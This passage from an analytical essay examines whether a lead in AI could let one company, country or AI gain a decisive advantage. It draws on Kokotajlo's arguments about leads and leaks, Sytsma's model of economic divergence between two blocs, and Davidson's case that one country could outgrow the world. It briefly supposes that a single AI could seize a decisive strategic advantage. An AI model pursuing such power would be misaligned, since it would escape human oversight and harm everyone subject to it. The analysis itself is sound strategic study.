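| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year |
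| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of these achievements were not quite equal. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 had a more limited design than the American one, and the first American astronaut did not reach orbit. Even so, the second country was never far behind by the standards of ordinary industrial development, though the third was often much later. China, for example, did not send a person into space until 2003.

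Bostrom argued that whether lags like these mattered would depend on the speed of the transition to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that even a gradual transition could have a single winner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then reasoned as follows:

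1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years is worth as much.
3. A project can build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It need not out-invent the rest of the world.
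4. Leaks and spying will not become 10 to 100 times faster, because people and institutions will still work at human speed.

He estimated at least a 30% chance that, in such a world, one project or one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. The measured lags of three to eight months already reach the lower end of his range, but progress is not yet fast enough to make them equivalent to a 30-year lag.

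In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, the rival needs about five weeks to find 100 ideas, so the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

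Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Holding a three-year lead through the whole transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

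A commenter asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. If so, faster progress by itself neither helps nor hurts the leader, because it shortens the leader's lead in time and the lead in time it needs by the same factor. The leader's advantage then depends on whether it gains secrets faster than they leak.

### Do leaks speed up too?

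A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the leader makes 20 more secret discoveries a year than its rival, and that half of its secrets leak each year. Its lead settles at 40 ideas, where 20 leak and 20 new ones replace them. Now let all discovery become ten times faster:

- If leaks also become ten times faster, the lead stays at 40 ideas.
- If leaks stay at the old rate, the lead climbs towards 400. It reaches about 180 after a year.

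In the second case, the lead in ideas grows more than fourfold in a year, even though the rival is fewer months behind. If the rival used to gain 100 ideas a year and now gains 1,000, it goes from about five months behind to about two. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the lead can still grow after Kokotajlo's correction removes the automatic advantage.

His fourth premise is therefore the crucial one. It seems fairly strong for staff, who still change jobs at human speed, and fewer people may know the secrets if AI systems do more of the research. It looks weaker for rediscovery, because the follower's AI systems can help. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Working out a rival's training method is much harder, but it also involves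 reconstructing something hidden from public clues.

Distillation already takes only weeks. Theft could also be faster than Kokotajlo's historical example suggests. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But its engineers had to produce plutonium as well as learn the design, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto enough suitable chips.

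So far followers have roughly kept pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed since October 2025, and Epoch AI's figure for the general lag of open-weight models has gone from about three months to four. The gap in capability has probably grown, since more progress now happens each month, but followers must have sped up considerably too. This speedup is much too small to show whether they could keep pace if research ran ten or a hundred times faster.

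Kokotajlo now thinks that leaks will speed up less than AI progress does, but he doesn't know if the difference will be large enough. In his review, he says a decisive advantage is plausible if one company does about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also notes that a company might gain control of its own government through lobbying and activism improved by AI, so it would not have to defeat a state.

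### The "singleton fallacy"

Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the expectation of a single winner has already failed. He thinks it depended on four assumptions: that large-scale training gives lasting protection against rivals, that its cost keeps them out, that governments stay passive, and that general intelligence comes from one large model. He considers all four false and says "multiple models at rough performance parity" now compete.

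Grogan's case on cost relies heavily on DeepSeek's reported training bill of under $6 million, which he compares with forecasts of $5 to 10 billion for a frontier model. But the $6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data, as the NSA, CISA and FBI complain, and DeepSeek's R1 matched a model from 2024, while the forecasts were for 2025 and 2026. Comparing compute directly, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. That is impressive, but the dollar figures imply about a thousandth. A lag of three to eight months isn't really parity either, and Grogan's paper stops in March 2026, just before what UK AISI calls some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

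Grogan's argument about governments is stronger, since the US government will probably not let a private company control the most powerful AI on its own terms. But this makes a *state* more likely to end up with the lead, and Grogan himself predicts a classified branch of AI with capabilities that the public can't see or measure. If intelligence now depends on combining models with tools and other software, a leader can do that too, with better models.

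### Models that the leader keeps

All the lags above are between models that outsiders can test. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of ten months.

Keeping a model private also stops rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it. They may not learn that a breakthrough has happened, so they have less reason to try to repeat it. The leader could still lose its advantage through departing staff, theft or a rival's independent discovery. Epoch AI expects that leaders could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

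A company that keeps its best model secret, however, gives up revenue that could pay for chips and staff, and a competitor that sells its best model may overtake it. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that AI companies often go years without a profit, so investors, a parent company or a government could support one through about five years of secrecy. That would be harder for a company that depends on sales to pay for its next generation of models.

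## When an early economic lead widens instead of closing

A country that leads in AI can use it to produce more and spend the extra income on chips. Its AI systems also do more real work, which gives its developers more to learn from. Meanwhile, its rivals copy its methods and invest in their own. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma models this competition mathematically to work out when a lead grows and when it fades.

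Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening a lead, until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter. The definition sets no minimum size for the lead, so a leader that is only 10% richer could have a decisive economic advantage if feedback is widening the gap, and one that is ten times richer could lack it if its rival is catching up. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could dominate others politically or militarily.

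### Four gaps between two blocs

The model has a leader and a follower, each of them a country or a group of countries. Each produces a single kind of good using capital, human workers and AI workers:

Output per person = capital^α × (technology × labour)^(1 − α)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Labour is 1 + ηa, where a is the number of AI workers per human and η is the productivity of each AI worker compared with a human. AI workers can do any job people can, so a bloc can keep adding them without running short of human labour.

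Sytsma follows four gaps between the blocs:

- The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's technology is.
- The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more labour the leader has because it has put more AI to work.
- The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.
- The income gap, Δy, measures how much more the leader produces per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 means five times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

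Better technology and wider deployment raise income directly and also make it worthwhile to invest more capital. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, part of the gain arrives late. For example, a leader with technology twice as good would at first be 62% richer, and twice as rich only after building up its capital.

### What moves the gaps

Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

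Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (Δz − Δh, when this is positive)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
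| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's extra deployment improves its technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

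The three λ terms cover the ways of catching up, such as copying, hiring and new investment. With λx at −0.14, catching up would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion.

The β term represents learning by doing. Only AI that is running produces experience to learn from, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. If the leader gets twice as much labour from AI as the follower, the leader's relative technology improves in a year by about 3.5% when β is 0.05 and about 87% when β is 0.9.

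The τ term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its chips, data centres or electricity allow. The range for μ corresponds to spending 0.3% to 10% of national income on AI infrastructure each year. Sytsma compares the top of that range to wartime mobilisation.

### The deployment flywheel and the reinvestment loop

The temporary head start eventually ends, so φ, ξ and ψ fall to zero. What happens next depends on the other terms.

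Take the case of ample hardware first, and suppose that λx is negative, so that the follower tends to catch up. A technology gap of Δx adds ρΔx to the deployment gap each year, while catching up removes a fraction |λz| of it. These balance when Δz = ρΔx / |λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρΔx / |λz| to the technology gap each year, and catching up removes |λx|Δx. The lead therefore widens if the gain exceeds the loss:

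βρ > λxλz

Both λ terms are negative, so their product is positive. Better technology leads to more deployment, which produces learning that improves the technology further. Sytsma calls this loop the deployment flywheel, or sometimes the development flywheel. It can widen a lead even while rivals constantly copy the leader.

Scarce hardware breaks the flywheel, because better technology no longer lets the leader deploy more. But the leader can still use its extra income to buy hardware. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is now Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap gains μΔx a year from better technology and changes by (λh + μ)Δh on its own account. The same reasoning as before gives the condition for the lead to widen:

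βμ > λx(λh + μ)

An early economic lead can widen through a reinvestment loop, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves technology, and better technology raises income. In this model, a chip shortage can protect the leader, who has more money to spend on relieving it, although shortages are often assumed to narrow the lead.

When hardware is ample, slow investment can delay but not prevent a lead from widening. When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, the condition for a widening lead is more complicated, but the reinvestment loop still drives the result. If λx is positive, the lead widens under either condition across the whole range that Sytsma simulated, because technology contributes to its own growth.

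Neither condition includes the size of the head start. The size affects how soon a gap becomes large, but the rates determine whether it grows at all.

### Four imagined futures

Sytsma chose several sets of values to represent different views of AI. In the "scaling wall", larger models stop bringing much improvement and rivals catch up quickly. In the "stable gap", feedback is moderate and hardware is scarce. The other two represent a strong deployment flywheel and an intelligence explosion. Putting the values into the two conditions gives:

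| Set of values | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Closes very slowly |
| Deployment flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Widens |

The stable gap shows how much hardware can matter. The lead would grow if chips were unlimited, but it shrinks when they are scarce because the leader reinvests too little to overcome the shortage. The logarithm of the ratio takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower would barely notice that it was catching up over Sytsma's 20-year horizon.

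The flywheel set has no self-reinforcing technology, and its AI workers are only about as productive as people. Rivals also catch up fairly fast, at 20% of the gap a year. The lead still widens because β and ρ are both 0.9, close to the top of their ranges. The log gap doubles about once a year while the leader has ample hardware, but the leader soon runs short, and doubling then takes about four and a half years.

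Doubling the logarithm of a ratio squares the ratio. With repeated doublings, a leader that is twice as rich becomes 4 times as rich, then 16 times, then 256 times. This is why gaps in the model become enormous whenever they widen.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and made investment either fast or slow, with 500 runs for each combination. He counted divergence as extreme if the leader became a hundred times richer per person than the follower within 20 years. If the two start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that gap.

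| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In every combination, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged. As the two conditions imply, a longer head start hardly changed that share, but it made hundredfold gaps more common.

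The remaining runs were formally divergent, but after 20 years their leaders were on average only about 30% richer than the followers. Such a gap might keep growing for a century without making anyone dominant, and it would be easy to mistake for ordinary economic inequality between countries.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx and therefore an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average to get there. Another 80 got there through the reinvestment loop, generally more slowly, and two through the deployment flywheel alone. The flywheel tends to use up the available hardware, after which further growth depends on reinvestment.

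### How much depends on one parameter

The shares in the table depend on the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so they aren't estimates of probability. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 to explore many possibilities, not to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. As a result, about 62.5% of his runs assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start, and none of those could converge.

About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepted all the other ranges and gave self-reinforcing technology a 20% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%. That estimate would rise to about 42% if they gave self-reinforcing technology a 50% chance.

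The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how fast software would improve after AI took over the research. He assumes that the leader's software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after leaks and imitation. On these assumptions, the leader's technology improves faster than the follower's by about 0.5 log units a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so setting it to 0.50 matches that estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model speeds the leader up by more than the estimate supports.

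This affects how the leader pulls away more than whether it can. A constant advantage of 0.5 a year would still make the leader's technology a hundred times better in a little over nine years, if it lasted that long.

There is even less evidence for β and ρ, which Sytsma says have no empirical precedent. If learning by doing were very powerful, a company with many more users than its rivals should steadily pull away from them. The close race that Cotra described among the top three American developers gives little sign of this, although it may be a poor guide to competition between whole economies. The growing capability gap between leading and open-weight models doesn't settle the sign of λx either, because a strong flywheel or a head start that hasn't ended yet could also widen the gap.

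### Trying to stop a lead from growing

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after falling badly behind. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times richer, and changed some of the values from then on.

One policy, "full-stack denial", cuts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and makes it harder for the leader to build infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

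| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the reinvestment loop because it weakens several parts of it at once. Strong denial cuts both learning by doing and reinvestment by 30%, and it lets the follower catch up slightly faster. Against an intelligence explosion, denial mostly acts on the consequences of the leader's better technology without removing the cause.

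The low success rate against explosions partly reflects how mild the policy is. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a positive λx negative only if λx started below 0.06. Such values make up 12% of the positive range, very close to the 11.5% of runs in which the policy succeeded. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would probably do better, but this model can't be used to determine whether one exists, because that depends on chips, secrecy and enforcement.

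The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, and it doesn't fit well with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If a follower can feasibly restore the balance even when its rival is five times richer, the rival's advantage wasn't decisive. Sytsma classified runs by whether the equations made the gap grow, without checking whether the follower could stop it.

It's also unclear how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person could cut the leader off from advanced chips. It would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, or have allies who did. American export controls on AI chips are a case of the leader restricting the follower. In the model, a leader that made it harder for its rival to catch up would raise λx and λh toward zero or above it, making a widening lead more likely.

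Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

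### When people remain a bottleneck

Assuming that AI can replace every worker removes a limit that might otherwise restrain the leader. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of labour can replace another. It is infinite if AI workers and people are interchangeable. If it is below 1, each kind of labour is of little use without the other.

Sytsma considers imperfect substitution in an appendix. He finds that a lead can still widen, and that imperfect substitution could make it either larger or smaller. The feedback loops that run through deployment are weak while AI does a small part of the work, and approach full strength as it comes to do most of it.

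That last step holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose a bloc goes from 10 AI workers per person to 100, each as productive as a human. Its labour input rises about ninefold with perfect substitution, but only by about 9% with an elasticity of one half. In the second case, each added AI worker is worth less than the one before, because the remaining human work limits output. A leader with ten times as many AI workers might then be hardly richer than its rival.

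In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether such bottlenecks can be eased, perhaps by testing drugs partly in computer simulations.

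Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much from current measurements about recursive self-improvement, the process that a positive λx represents. Most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. METR's measurements at Anthropic, which also rely mostly on checkable tasks, don't refute this, but they suggest that AI can speed up a company's progress considerably before it can write a good paper unaided.

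Slow institutions would not necessarily close a lead, however. Suppose they make both the leader's use of better technology and the follower's catch-up in deployment ten times slower. Then ρ and λz both fall by a factor of ten, so whichever of βρ and λxλz was larger stays larger. In Sytsma's flywheel example with ample hardware, the log gap would double in almost four years instead of one. That gives governments more time to respond, but the gap still grows. To make it shrink, institutions must hold back the leader more than the follower, or limit how much AI can add to output.

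### A follower that puts AI to work first

In every run, the leader starts level with or ahead of the follower in technology, deployment and hardware. A real follower might be ahead in one of them. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a Chinese strategy of building cheaper, specialised AI into the country's main industries. China could become much more productive this way even if its best models and its hardware lag, and gaining earlier might then help it improve both.

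In Sytsma's flywheel example, the two loops are equally strong, so with ample hardware, the bloc that is ahead on technology and deployment combined eventually wins. Suppose one bloc's technology is 50% better (a log gap of 0.41), but the other gets twice as much labour from deployment (a log gap of 0.69). The bloc with the worse technology overtakes its rival and then pulls away. Feedback can therefore make a bloc's economy dominant even if a rival built the best model.

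*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the Chinese and American economies, also gives the follower a chance. The United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI systems work independently, growth depends mainly on their number and capability, and China does well because both are rising fast there. AI also works independently in Sytsma's model, but the leader usually wins. The difference comes largely from the models' assumptions about who can add AI workers faster. The American position looks stronger on present hardware. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the country's compute advantage over China at about nine to one and argues that more compute means more AI workers.

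The economist Jason Furman expects less divergence for a different reason. Interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he says that the United States and China will each keep copying what the other works out. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver, but most people can manage with 100. If so, a better frontier model would add little to deployment in most of the economy, and ρ would be small. Social networks became dominant because people had to join the one their friends used, but a person can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough.

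### Fixed rates, absent allies

Sytsma keeps most of the rates constant for 20 years. This is a strong assumption when λx is positive, because it means research never becomes hard enough to stop the technology gap from reinforcing itself. The assumption may also be wrong for followers, who have more to copy when they are further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap. A hundredfold gap is therefore less secure than the finding that a lead can widen while knowledge is still spreading.

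In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and diffusion from the leader. The paper measures the lag in time, as Kokotajlo did with his two cars, whereas Sytsma measures the gap in capability. The same race could therefore show a steady lag in time but a widening lead in capability.

The model also has only two blocs, which have no allies and do not trade goods with each other. In reality, a third country could sell chips to the follower or share research with it, which would help it catch up. The follower could also buy AI services from the leader. Sytsma thinks both might gain from this, but the follower would have less reason to develop its own technology and could become dependent on its rival.

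Politics inside the leading bloc might also slow it down. The model leaves out unemployment, retraining and the question of who gets the new income, and it assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. Sytsma's later *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws together 26 games in which players dealt with severe economic disruption from AI, including the possible collapse of social legitimacy and economic stability. The bloc that deploys AI fastest might face such a crisis first. If its voters or rulers then restricted AI while the follower kept deploying it, the lead could close.

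Sytsma's income gaps are also all per person, which makes them an imperfect guide to power. If the leader had a quarter of the follower's population, a hundredfold gap in income per person would make its total output 25 times as large, but a twofold gap would leave its total output only half as large.

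## Whether one country could outproduce the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than all of theirs combined. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that the country that leads in AI might eventually produce more than 99% of world output. Davidson looks at a country's share of total output, whereas Sytsma compares income per person.

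No country produces anywhere near 99% of world output today. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States produces about 25%, China 20%, the European Union 15%, Japan 4% and the United Kingdom 3%. Adjusting for price differences between countries puts the United States at about 15%, behind China. The International Monetary Fund also expects the US economy to grow more slowly than the world economy in 2026, at 2.3% compared with 3.1%, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

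### Why accelerating growth favours the leader

If two economies both grow 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If growth instead speeds up as economies get bigger, the larger one grows faster and the ratio increases.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why AI might speed up growth. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI and robots could restore the loop, because an economy could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers. Davidson concluded that world growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and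 Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest, would limit this acceleration.

To see what acceleration does to a lead, suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Its path is then

Size = constant / time left

where "time left" is the time until the formula gives an infinite size. The economy doubles whenever the time left halves. A follower on the same path, 12 months behind, always has 12 months more left than the leader:

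| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Leader's size compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 15 months | 5 times |
| 1 month | 13 months | 13 times |
| 1 week | 53 weeks | 53 times |

One month before the limit, the leader produces 93% of the two economies' combined output. Its share passes 99% only in the last four days, when the formula is least believable.

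No real economy can become infinite, since factories take time to build and the supply of energy and materials is finite. The long-run ratio between the leader's economy and the follower's depends on how the acceleration ends. If both economies stop at the same maximum size, the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and stops growing one month before the formula would make its economy infinite. It is still 7 times as large as the follower six months later, but the two are equal after 12 months. If growth instead settles at a fixed doubling time, the ratio also settles. With a 12-month lead, the leader stays twice as large if economies double every year, and 4,096 times as large if they double every month.

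Davidson's own example has a much longer lead. He imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which at today's 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead on the same growth path. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99% of their combined output.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

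The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many times the leading country's economy can double during its lead. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the doubling time from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy shifts towards machinery, metals and construction. Under these assumptions, the economy could double roughly every year if it reinvested all its output, or every 20 months if it reinvested half.

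Reaching that point would take time, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a later instalment of the underlying calculation, allows for better production methods and shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, which amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen.

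Even these fast rates don't turn a short lead into 99% of world output. If economies double every year, Binder's two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. If they double every four months, a 12-month lead gives it eight times as much. Economies would have to double about every seven and a half weeks for a 12-month lead to produce Davidson's factor of 128. Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but nobody has shown how to achieve it.

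Binder's economy also has a constant maximum growth rate, because its technology never improves. A large economy of this kind grows no faster than a small one, so a leader's only advantage is starting earlier. Davidson's argument, by contrast, depends on growth continuing to accelerate.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries that trade share many of the benefits of size. If the United States had 25% of world output and stopped trading with other countries, those countries could form a trading bloc with the other 75% and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

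He thinks the leader in AI could outproduce the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would raise the United States' share to about 72% and China's to two thirds. But the comparison is weak because Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, only went from 1% to 8% and never came close to producing half of the world's output.

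A coalition would need less growth than a single country to outproduce the rest of the world. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia already produce slightly more than half of world output, though their share is well under half after adjusting for price differences between countries. They would also have to act together for years, and even a prosperous alliance is not a singleton if each member can refuse to cooperate.

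Breaking off trade would shrink the economy of even a bloc that produced most of the world's output. No country makes advanced chips on its own, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. But if a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its size while the rest of the world fell to half, the two sides would produce the same amount. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely. A leader whose economy doubled every year might also accept a few months of slower growth to gain dominance.

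Members of the winning bloc could later be outgrown by a faction within it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson finds this objection less convincing when a shared ideology holds the bloc together, or when the bloc is a single country whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

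### Why the leader would have to try hard

Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument. Suppose American companies have by far the best AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so the companies can earn the most by selling their AI's services there. An American system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots with German machines. The German government could then tax the robots' output, and German engineers could take the robots apart. Since several American companies would be competing for German customers, the Germans might also keep much of the profit.

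To keep its technology from spreading, the US government would have to forbid sales that make American companies and citizens richer. The bans would probably have to cover friendly democracies, and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread. He thinks the effort would most likely come from a US-led coalition that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

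The "peaceful" route is less peaceful than it appears. The leader attacks nobody, but it deliberately withholds technology from other countries so that they fall behind. Those countries would have plenty of warning and a strong motive to resist.

### Sunlight and the asteroids

Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than any possible on this planet.

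Such a country could make a temporary lead permanent. If growth on Earth reached a limit, followers would eventually catch up, as in the example above. But if a country with 90% of world output had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the followers would run out of resources long before they caught up. This would preserve an existing lead without enlarging it. Space could make a country dominant in the first place only if the race for its resources were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of world output could take, say, 99% of them. Davidson doesn't know whether the race would work that way.

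*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, argues that starting early would be a large advantage. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The builders would use energy from the first panels to mine asteroids and make more panels. The essay estimates that someone who started four years after a rival would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match the rival's $500 million. The leader could also place its panels closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

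One reader of the essay replied that anyone with machines able to do this could also use them to expand industry on Earth, so competitors would already be racing and would be unlikely to wait years. Another pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that no one could hide an effort large enough to develop it. The essay's estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm is mainly its author's judgement.

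Access to space is already very concentrated. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, reports that SpaceX, an American company, launches nearly 80% of the payload sent into space. In a Forethought podcast (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why the American share of launch capacity could reach around 99% once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service. Dominance in launches might decide who builds the first self-sustaining factories in space, but it would matter less once those factories were running, because builders could then use material already in space.

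### Could a small country or a company do it?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson underestimates a leader's chances. He argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. A lead of years would definitely be enough, he says, and a lead of months might be. In his example, Israel gets superintelligence six months before the United States. It would sell drugs, films and software to the rest of the world, buy minerals and machinery with the proceeds, and keep its best AI and industrial technology for itself. By the time the Americans were converting factories to make their first robots, Israel would have large numbers of far better ones.

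In an earlier version of the example, Israel was ahead but the United States had over ten times as much compute. He dropped that version because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people or AI would do the reverse engineering. Kokotajlo again assumes that people would do it at human speed, so a superintelligence's products would be obsolete before German engineers understood them. Davidson expects the Germans to have powerful AI too, bought from a competing American company or from China. He accepts that reverse engineering might well be too slow if that AI were six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion. But he expects the software explosion to end before industry finishes growing, so followers would get equally good AI with years of industrial growth still to come.

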